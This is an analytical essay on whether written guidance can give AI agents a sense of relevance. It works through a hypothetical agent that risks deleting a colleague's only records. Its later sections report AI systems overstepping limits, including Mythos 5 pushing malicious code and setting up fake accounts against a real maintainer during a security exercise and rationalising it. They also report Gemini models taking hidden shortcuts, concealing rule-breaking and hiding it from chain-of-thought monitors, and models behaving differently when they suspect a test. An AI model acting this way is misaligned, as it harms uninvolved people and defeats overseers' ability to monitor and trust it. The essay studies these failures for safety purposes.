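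Instructions can also distract a model. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the car-wash experiment with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly in all 100 runs with the short prompt that told it to set out the situation, task, action and result. Jo then put the same instruction into the prompt of a working product, a job-interview assistant. That prompt had 60 or more lines and also covered style, length and the use of numbers. With the longer prompt, the model answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

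In a separate trial, the model opened its reply with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps, recognized that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it has reasoned. This is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing those lines. The long prompt also included an instruction to speak as a candidate in an interview, which could have affected the answer by itself. Whatever the cause, an instruction that worked perfectly on its own mostly stopped working among dozens of other reasonable ones, which suggests that guiding a model with a long document may be unreliable.

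## Why written guidance for AI depends on a sense of relevance

Behavior guidance can be far longer than the prompt that made Jo's instruction fail, and it has to work in situations nobody foresaw when writing it.

Suppose Tom asks an AI agent at noon to free 200 gigabytes on a shared server by three o'clock for a large calculation. The agent finds 120 gigabytes of temporary files and a 90-gigabyte folder that nobody has opened for four years. Deleting both would free enough space, but the folder holds the records of a colleague, Priya, who is on leave. An old log lists a backup on a second machine, and a maintenance note records that the IT department wiped that machine in March. The agent has to connect these two documents to see that the folder is the only copy, because neither is alarming by itself.

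The agent's developer has written 100 provisions about how it should behave. They include doing what the user asks, avoiding unwanted side effects, respecting other people's interests and not bothering users with needless questions. These are all sensible, but none of them mentions folders or backups.

Nothing in the guidance marks the folder as important. Its owner's name is one detail among thousands on the server, and an old folder that nobody opens is usually a good thing to delete. The wiped backup is an unstated condition, like the missing oars in McCarthy's river puzzle.

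An agent that notices the problem must still work out which provision applies to it. Removing files is the task Tom set, so the provision about side effects doesn't clearly apply, though it seems the obvious choice. Whether he wanted to lose these particular files depends on what he would say if he knew about them. The provision about needless questions might also apply, and it would be a reason not to ask him.

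The agent also has to know when to stop checking. If the server holds 40,000 files and looking for a second copy of each takes two seconds, checking them all will take 22 hours, and Tom has three. Dennett's R1 would have deleted the folder at once, while his R2D1 would still be checking when the deadline passed.

### Writing the connections down

The developer might try to close these gaps by stating which facts bear on which provisions. If the agent knows 1,000 facts about the server, there are

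$$100 \times 1{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

pairings of a provision with a fact. Even this leaves out Priya's records, because the log and the maintenance note matter only in combination. If facts can matter two at a time, the number of pairings is

$$100 \times \binom{1000}{2} = 100 \times 499{,}500 = 49{,}950{,}000$$

Nearly all of these connections are irrelevant, just as nearly all of McCarthy and Hayes's pairs matched an action with a property it didn't change. With attention, a language model doesn't have to go through the connections one by one. But the person writing the guidance can't write out 50 million of them for one server, let alone for every situation the agent will meet.

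The developer could instead write one general rule that the agent must check, before deleting anything, whether it is the only copy of something that somebody needs. This would save Priya's records if the agent applied it, but the agent has to recognize when it applies. Most temporary files are the only copy of something, and somebody might conceivably need one. Moving the folder to a drive that empties itself every month, or converting Priya's scans to a blurrier format, could destroy the records without counting as deleting. A further rule could define "deleting" and "needs", but the agent would then have to recognize which cases fit those definitions, and this is how Dreyfus's regress of contexts begins.

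Some rules don't require a sense of relevance because a machine can easily detect when they apply. For instance, if the developer blocked the delete command, the agent would need no judgment to comply, but it also couldn't free any space.

### Side effects and the frame problem

Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe this kind of accident in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They imagine a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and there may be too many such harms to penalize each one. They suggest that the designer really wants the robot to do the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", and they add in a footnote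 that this seems related to the frame problem.

McCarthy and Hayes wanted to avoid listing everything that an action leaves unchanged, and Amodei and colleagues had the closely related aim of not listing everything that an agent *should* leave unchanged. A default with exceptions would help in both cases. In the first case, the default is the common-sense law of inertia, which is the assumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them. That is roughly true of the world, so a program that relies on it will usually be right. But an agent has no tendency to leave vases alone unless somebody gives it that tendency.

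The simplest default they considered was a penalty for changing things. If $s_0$ is the state of the world at the start and $s_i$ is its state now, the designer subtracts some multiple of the distance between them,

$$d(s_i, s_0),$$

from the agent's reward. Amodei and colleagues called this very naive, because the agent would resist all change, whoever caused it. On Tom's server, it would have a reason to stop people from saving new files. A better version compares the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for instance when a robot is already carrying a heavy box.

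Both versions also need a way to measure change. Depending on the measure, a spinning fan might count as staying the same or as changing constantly. This is a practical form of Fodor's fridgeon puzzle, in which the amount of change depends on which properties count. If change is measured in gigabytes, deleting the temporary files is a bigger change than deleting Priya's records. A measure works only if it already reflects what matters to people.

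Amodei and colleagues also discussed penalizing an agent for having too much influence, so that a cleaning robot wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Empowerment, one existing measure of influence, is the maximum information an agent's actions can carry about its future surroundings. By this measure, a button that cuts off power to a million houses counts for at most one bit, since the agent can only press it or not.

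In hindsight, the most promising suggestion in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was to learn constraints on side effects from many different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but neither should knock over the furniture.

Later papers kept returning to how much the agent has to know. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argued that any model of a complex real-world setting, whether written by people or learned by a machine, will inevitably be incomplete. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which cites McCarthy and Hayes, judged side effects by how they affect tasks that might come later. By that criterion, deleting Priya's folder is bad because nobody could use her records again, while few people would miss a temporary file. The agent would still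 need some idea of which later tasks were likely. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), an agent that avoids side effects has to understand the value of everything around it in relation to its objective, which is hard even for people.

These proposals were mostly for agents that pursued a numerical reward and had no common sense. A developer can now tell a language model to avoid side effects, and the model's training text will have included a great deal about vases, sockets and backups. The model can often follow this instruction, whereas Amodei and colleagues could only roughly describe the constraint.

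### Whether good conduct needs exceptionless principles

Putting the constraint into words raises an old dispute in ethics. Moral generalists think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and moral particularists deny this. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons brought the frame problem into the dispute in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009). They think the lessons of the problem support the claims that exceptionless general principles can't fully capture morality and that people can master it anyway.

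Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, uses promises to illustrate how exceptions to a moral rule accumulate. Having promised to do something is normally a reason to do it, unless someone forced you to promise. But a forced promise may still count if the point was to stop you from harming innocent people. A freely given promise to strangle a neighbor's cat doesn't count, so we might exclude promises to do something immoral. We would also need an exception for when the other person has asked you not to keep the promise. We could say that a promise counts unless there is a good explanation of why it doesn't, which covers every case but leaves the reader to find the explanation. Almost any fact can become relevant. The color of your shoelaces normally has no moral importance, but it does if you promised your girlfriend you would wear yellow ones.

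The claim that people can master morality without such principles is better supported than the claim that there are none. As generalists point out, people can see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar has rules. Morality could likewise have principles that nobody consults. The claim about mastery matters more to developers, because it means a model might learn to act well even if nobody can write it a complete set of rules.

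In 2006, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defended moral principles with an argument that also starts from human limits. Wise people have finite minds, yet they reliably notice what is morally relevant. McKeever and Ridge thought this would be impossible if the number of potentially relevant features were unlimited or unmanageably large. They concluded that the number must be manageable, and that we could in principle state these features in rules with the exceptions built in.

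Tsu replies that only a few of these features are present on any one occasion, and that a wise person needs to be sensitive only to those. An experienced art critic notices what matters in a painting, even if there is no limit to what could matter in paintings generally. This answers the worry about how many features could matter, but the person still has to pick out the few that do from everything else that is present. Tsu adds that it is widely accepted that people don't have the frame problem, since they normally grasp what is relevant straight away. This describes the ability without explaining it, and people do overlook things, as in Shea's example of the climbers.

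Principles can be useful without being complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* gives several practical arguments for them. People who adopt a principle in advance may find it harder to bend their duties in their own favor later. Principles may also make people more predictable, which helps them cooperate. Much of the research comparing rules with expert judgment in other fields finds that the rules do better. Particularists answer that relying on principles makes people inflexible, and that the remedy for bad judgment is to look harder at the case. Predictability is a strong reason for a company whose model talks to millions of people to use principles. Horgan and Timmons could accept this, since *Editorial Note* (Musschenga and Heeger, 2009) says that Horgan and Timmons's argument leaves important roles for general principles in forming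 and justifying moral judgments.

Applying useful principles still takes judgment. The encyclopedia entry cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's example that teachers must assign work appropriate to their students' abilities. A teacher could know everything about the students and still have to decide how hard is too hard. The philosopher Richard Holton suggested that moral principles contain an unstated "that's it". On his view, a lie is wrong if, given the facts, no other principle overrides the one against lying. As with McCarthy's circumscription, somebody still has to collect the relevant facts first.

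### What Anthropic and OpenAI leave to judgment

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), one of the main reasons for replacing it was that Claude struggled to apply the guidelines to new situations. Most of the January 2026 version describes factors and priorities for Claude to weigh to reach "more holistic judgments", including in situations that rules might fail to anticipate. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude is highly capable, so it wants to trust Claude's judgment the way people trust experienced senior professionals to use theirs instead of following "rigid checklists". Anthropic also tries to explain its reasoning so that Claude can understand it and ideally agree.

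Claude's constitution states broad values, but it also defines terms, works through examples, ranks priorities and separates strong duties from weak ones, as Shany points out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. The constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it.

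Anthropic gives Claude some fixed rules, which it calls hard constraints. One, Fortune reported, is that Claude must never give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic has these limits mainly because it worries that its efforts to give Claude good enough values will fail. The constraints therefore guard mainly against bad values, and they offer less protection when Claude overlooks a relevant fact. Claude doesn't have to weigh a hard constraint against other considerations, but it does have to recognize that a request would contribute to an attack before the constraint can have any effect.

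OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, centers on the chain of command, a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the company's own objectives can conflict, so the model needs this clearly defined way to settle the trade-offs. The chain of command also covers instructions that leave things out. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes agents as filling in the details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

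Tom's request is an instruction of this kind. Ranking instructions doesn't help Priya, because she is on leave and hasn't given any. Whether her records are safe depends on the agent's care about side effects, and the agent has to judge which ones to worry about.

The fixed part of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) concerns harmful instructions. The model should follow users and developers unless an instruction falls into specific categories that require it to refuse or give a safer answer. OpenAI calls these cases particularly challenging because helping the user conflicts directly with preventing harm. For mistakes, which are more likely on Tom's server, the document recommends controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. An agent that followed this advice would tell Tom about the folder, but only if it had noticed that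 the folder was worth mentioning.

OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a plan to carry sand in an open funnel, and removed outdated guidance for models that predate written reasoning. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an October update that gave clearer guidance on five core values, human intent and oversight.

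Both companies use examples to show how general provisions apply. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, criticizes OpenAI's examples for often coming from the "most convenient world", which lacks the complications that make real decisions hard. If so, they give little practice in finding what is relevant. An example about Priya's folder would teach a model more if it mentioned the wiped machine only in a maintenance note than if it opened by saying that the folder was the only copy.

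### Guidance for a reader who already understands the world

Guidance may seem to work only if the reader already has a sense of relevance. The best argument that the problem dissolves, so that people writing guidance never have to face it, is that guidance does need such a reader and a language model is one. Dennett's designers had to install everything a robot needed to know, but a company that hires an office worker doesn't. Its handbook can leave out what a sensible employee would already know. A sensible new employee would call Priya before deleting her folder, even though no handbook mentions her.

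On this argument, common sense fills each gap in Tom's case. People's records matter, and an only copy is irreplaceable, as many stories about lost manuscripts make clear. The agent can see what is wrong with destroying the records and why Tom wouldn't want it, so it doesn't need to match the folder with a provision. It also doesn't have to check 40,000 files. A sensible person would look into the large folder with a colleague's name on it and skip the temporary files.

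The dissertation *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* argues that Fodor's challenge rests on a standard of rationality that nobody could meet, and that we should replace it with one that can be met. By such a standard, an agent that makes reasonable checks before deleting temporary files has done its job, even if one of the files turns out to have been important.

Guidance then only has to correct bad tendencies left by training, such as accepting false premises, and set priorities where sensible people would disagree. For example, common sense doesn't settle whether Tom's company would rather miss a deadline or phone someone on leave, so somebody has to tell the model.

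This also resolves the problem of the 50 million pairings, because the document's length depends on how many corrections and priorities the model needs, not on how many situations it will meet. The common-sense law of inertia saved programmers labor in the same way. When OpenAI deleted its guidance for older models, it removed corrections that newer models no longer needed. If a model needed no corrections or priorities at all, there would be nothing to write. thezvi imagines a rock with "DO THE RIGHT THING" written on it, and says a reader who understood this well enough would need neither the rock nor any other rules.

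Current models are not that reader, but the argument only requires their common sense to be about as good as a competent employee's. In Li and colleagues' matched pairs, the best models did about as well as people. Those questions were short, though, and included everything except the unstated condition. Tom's agent, by contrast, has to find the maintenance note before it can use what it knows about backups.

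Setting priorities also helps only with considerations the model has noticed. When models pointed out that the sand would fall through the funnel but planned the trips anyway, a clearer priority might well have stopped them. It would not help a model that never thought about the funnel. Corrections have a related weakness. Developers have to know where a model's common sense goes wrong before they can correct it, and they may find out only after somebody has lost their records.

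A developer could test the argument by running the task on Tom's server twice, once as described and once with the backup still intact on the second machine, and measuring the agent's selectivity. A sensible agent would ask about the folder in the first case and delete it in the second. An agent that asked both times would keep Priya's records safe, but its selectivity would be zero, and Tom might miss his deadline.

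## Whether the problem is dissolved or hidden in the model's judgment

Suppose Tom's agent stops and asks him about Priya's folder. That is the right thing to do, but its developer may not know why it asked. The agent may have connected the backup log with the maintenance note. Or it may ask about every folder over 50 gigabytes, in which case it could delete a small folder of irreplaceable records without asking.

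Someone who distrusts guidance based on judgment could turn this into a general objection:

1. Guidance that relies on judgment leaves the model to choose which facts are relevant.
2. The model makes this choice in its weights.
3. Neither the people who wrote the guidance nor the people who use the model can read the choice there.
4. So they can't tell a sound choice from a lucky one until a case goes wrong.

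If this is right, people who write guidance still face the relevance problem, but a model's common sense hides it from them.

Such guidance leaves the choice to the model by design. The claim about the weights is not quite right for a model that reasons in writing, because people can read some of its reasoning. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what is hidden.

### Mechanism, reasons and prediction

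A decision has an opaque mechanism if nobody knows how the network arrived at it. The developer could print every weight and every attention score from the moment the agent asked about the folder and still not know which computations mattered. Activation patching has begun to reduce this kind of opacity, but mostly in small models doing simple tasks.

The agent's reasons are opaque if nobody knows which facts affected its decision. The developer may not be able to tell whether the agent responded to the wiped backup, to Priya's name or just to the size of the folder.

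The agent's judgment is also opaque in that nobody can predict what it will do in a new case, such as a folder of scanned contracts whose only other copy is on a laptop that someone has just sold.

A decision can be opaque in one of these ways but not another. Tom can predict that a careful colleague would phone Priya, though he knows nothing about the colleague's neurons. A chess program's next move can surprise its author even when its code is public. The developer can find out whether the wiped backup mattered by restoring it and running the agent again, without understanding the model's weights.

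The objection is that because a model's mechanism is opaque, its reasons and future behavior are opaque too. But we can test whether the agent's choice to ask about the folder was lucky by running the same case with the backup intact. If the agent still asks, the choice was lucky. Supporting the objection's conclusion therefore requires evidence that a model's behavior and written reasoning are poor guides to what it treats as relevant.

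### Different choices under written guidance

If a written specification for model behavior settled how to act, models would tend to agree about what it requires. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another, and collected responses from 12 leading models. Responses violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly as in those where they agreed.

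Zhang and colleagues traced some of the trouble to the documents, which had principles that contradict one another, wording that allows several interpretations, and passages too coarse to separate better responses from worse ones. Model families also differed systematically in which values they prioritized. The researchers take this as a sign that models acquire a character of their own even when their developers train them toward similar goals.

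This partly supports the objection, because a person reading only the document could not have predicted each model's choice. But the researchers found the differences by comparing responses, without looking inside any model. Developers can do the same, and treat disagreement between models on a scenario as a sign that the guidance needs clarifying.

Disagreement between families of models doesn't show that they read the same sentence in different ways, because it could come from differences in their training. The scenarios also stated the conflict between values, whereas Tom's agent has to discover that there is one. And comparing models can't reveal a fact that all of them overlook. Wide agreement can be falsely reassuring, as it would have been when 42 of 53 models recommended walking to the car wash.

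### What written reasoning leaves out

Reading a model's chain of thought seems a more direct way to learn what influenced its answer. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it mentions those influences.

Google learned how easily training can make reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

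During training, words about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% is easy to misread. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silent and 89 mentioned. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth. Most of the drop in wording would come from the model writing less about shortcuts it still acknowledged. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a big improvement even though the model was cheating more.

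In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This was a small run and not part of any product, but Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Developers don't always manage to keep to such a policy. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic made the same kind of mistake in about 8% of the training episodes for its Claude Mythos Preview model, and it was at least the second such incident at the company. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.)

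Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment in which researchers penalized a model for using the phrase "ground truth" in its final output. The phrase almost vanished from its reasoning as well, although the model still solved the problem by reading the answer from a variable with that name. Training a model to give users acceptable explanations may therefore also change what it writes when it is working something out.

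Another difficulty is that even faithful reasoning can omit a relevant fact. Suppose the agent deletes Priya's folder and its reasoning doesn't mention the backup. The agent may have realized that the folder was the only copy and deleted it anyway without saying so, which would make its reasoning unfaithful. But if it never made the connection, its reasoning is faithful, because the wiped backup played no part in the decision. The text is the same in both cases, and only a reader who already knows that the backup was wiped can see that anything is missing.

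### Sixteen facts and one order

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the company's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

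In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how the model had understood the situation. In a simulation without internet access, the researchers replayed the moment before it submitted the code. On long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces earlier text with a summary to save space in the context window. The researchers edited this summary, removing misleading words such as "persona" and adding information indicating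 that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They ran 25 trials with no added pieces of information, 25 with two, and so on up to 16. Separately, they asked the model questions about the same situations.

With about four or more additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked as often as before, and it attacked in every trial with all 16 additions, so its selectivity for these facts was about zero.

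Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in only three of 25 trials. Those three attacks are alarming, but the other 22 trials may matter more to anyone writing behavior guidance. A direct order mostly worked where 16 facts pointing to the same conclusion had no effect. Guidance based on judgment relies on the model to reach such conclusions from the facts alone.

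Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm a real person. But the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their own answers.

The replay may also exaggerate the problem, because every trial began with an attack already under way and the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. They then built 100 new scenarios in which the summary described failed attempts at the exercise. In these scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and Opus 5 did so in 1%. An inherited plan could explain much of what Opus 5 did in the replay, though it explains less about Mythos 5.

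### Unnoticed, outweighed or explained away

Perhaps the models decided without considering that the maintainer was real. In the replayed attacks, they raised the possibility of real harm in their written reasoning in 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, they may have failed to use what they knew, as R1 did with the bomb. A model's ability to answer a question about harm doesn't count against this explanation, because the question directs its attention to harm and nothing in the task did.

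The other possibility is that the model considered the fact but gave the task more weight. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a clear case of this from a different setting. After an unexpected response from one of its tools, Gemini 3 identified in its reasoning both the rule that applied and a way to comply with it, so it had not overlooked the rule. It broke the rule anyway and concealed this from the user.

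Järviniemi and colleagues favor a third explanation for Mythos 5, motivated reasoning, in which the model considered whether the maintainer was real but leaned toward the answer that would let it carry on. They collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes argued that it was in a simulation because the clocks showed 2026, although 2026 was the correct year.

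All the invalid arguments the researchers observed supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas a model that merely reasoned badly should make some mistakes in each direction. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which a lack of ability wouldn't explain. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training details and describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

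Each explanation calls for a different remedy. As with the sand and the funnel, a firmer priority can help only a model that has noticed the problem. A model that hasn't noticed it may just need a reminder to consider who else an action affects. Neither remedy would do much for a model that explains the harm away, because it could agree that real people come first and still conclude that nobody real was involved.

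Varying the stakes could help tell the explanations apart. A model that weighs harm against finishing its task should attack less often as the harm gets worse, while the size of the harm should make no difference to a model that never considers it. The 16 additions didn't test this, because they made it more certain that the maintainer was real without making the harm any greater. The order not to attack doesn't distinguish the explanations either, because it could have worked as a reminder or as an additional consideration that the task couldn't outweigh.

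### Judges, reasons and appeals

People who defend the use of judgment can reply that human judgment is opaque too. Nobody can read a judge's decision in the judge's brain, and legal systems don't try to. They look at how the judge decides a series of cases, ask for written reasons and let the losing side appeal.

Written reasons are useful even if they don't describe how the judge reached the decision, because others can use them to predict how she will decide similar cases. Suppose a judge rules for a tenant and writes that the landlord gave notice a week late. Her real reason may have been that she disliked the landlord. But the next tenant who gets late notice can quote her ruling, and if she decides that case differently, she will have to explain why.

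Developers can treat a model's reasons as predictions in the same way. If Tom's agent says it asked about the folder because the backup was gone, the developer can restore the backup and see whether the agent stops asking. AISI's replay was a test of this kind. Mythos 5 had justified its attack by treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. When the researchers added information to the contrary, the model attacked anyway, so the reason it had given was not the only cause.

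The comparison with judges weakens after that, because a judge remembers her rulings and has a reputation to protect. A chatbot won't be embarrassed by contradicting itself, and if it gives Tom a reason today, it will usually have no record of that reason in tomorrow's conversation unless somebody supplies one.

Appeals also depend on someone knowing that a decision was made. The tenant and the landlord both know who won, but Priya is on leave, took no part in the conversation, and may not find out for months that her records are gone. When a model overlooks a fact, the person it matters to is often not there to mention it.

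### Choices hidden in fixed rules

If a developer replaces the model's judgment with fixed rules, somebody still has to choose the rules, and the reasons for that choice may also be hidden. Suppose a rule lets the agent delete anything that nobody has opened for three years and requires it to ask about everything else. Whoever wrote the rule assumed that old files don't matter and chose three years as the limit, but the rule doesn't record why. It would also let the agent delete Priya's folder, which nobody has opened for four years.

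Still, anyone can see that the limit is three years. Priya could read the rule before going on leave and object that her records are older than that. She couldn't do the same with an instruction to respect other people's interests, because she can't tell from the wording what the model will take her interests to be.

This advantage shrinks when the model has to interpret the rule's terms. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it sometimes argued that a responsible exercise would never have it attack an uninvolved stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. It thus used the principle that should have protected the maintainer to conclude that the maintainer needed no protection. In rare cases, it even treated the maintainer's absence from a list of forbidden targets as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although no such list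 could name every stranger on the internet.

### What paired tests can and cannot expose

A model can be less opaque than a person about which facts made a difference, because developers can put it in the same situation a thousand times and change one fact at a time. A judge who hears the same case twice, by contrast, will remember it, and an office worker who has lost a colleague's records can't go back to that morning with the backup intact.

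Written reasoning can reveal differences that behavior alone doesn't. In AISI's 100 new scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, so they look equally safe from the results alone. But the reasons Opus 5.5 gave for holding back were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles. If those statements are accurate, GPT-5.5 was partly lucky to avoid an attempt, and the researchers could see this before anything went wrong. The objection's conclusion is therefore too strong.

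Predicting what a model will do in new cases is harder. Suppose an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure. The highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 perfect tests, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in a million conversations involving similar cases. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble the cases the agent will meet, but developers rely on the agent's judgment for cases they can't foresee. A tester can build a matched pair only after thinking of the fact that differs between the two versions.

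The model may also respond to being in a test, a fact that the testers didn't intend to include. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less in AISI's scenarios than Mythos 5 did, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test might act differently on Tom's server.

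The objection therefore fails for any fact that somebody has thought to vary in a test, as long as the model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. But if nobody has thought of a fact, the first warning may indeed be a case that goes wrong.

### One model in a million conversations

When people exercise judgment, their mistakes usually differ. Suppose 1,000 employees each manage a different server with a folder like Priya's. If each has an independent 5% chance of overlooking the wiped backup, the company should expect to lose about 50 folders, and nearly always between 30 and 70.

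If copies of one model manage all 1,000 servers, and there is a 5% chance that this model has a blind spot for wiped backups and deletes the folder every time, the expected loss is still 50 folders. But the actual loss will be either none or all 1,000.

In general, if *n* decisions each have a probability *p* of going wrong, and ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors, the variance in the number of errors is

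$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

The standard deviation is about 7 folders if employees err independently (ρ = 0) and about 218 if the errors are identical (ρ = 1). Real cases lie in between, because employees share training and habits, and a model's answers vary from one run to the next. But that variation can be small, as with the 33 models that never gave the right answer about the car wash in ten attempts.

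Shared errors also undermine second opinions. If one employee checks another's work and each has an independent 5% chance of missing a problem, both will miss it only 0.25% of the time. But if a model misses a problem because of a blind spot, a second copy of the model will probably miss it too. Using another company's model should help, but only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and models trained on much of the same text may make many of the same ones.

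Failures are easier to detect and correct when every copy fails in the same way. A thousand similar complaints are easier to recognize as a pattern than 50 unrelated ones, and a developer who finds the cause can correct every copy at once, which no company could do with 1,000 employees. But this depends on people noticing the losses and complaining, which could take a long time if nobody has opened the folders for four years.
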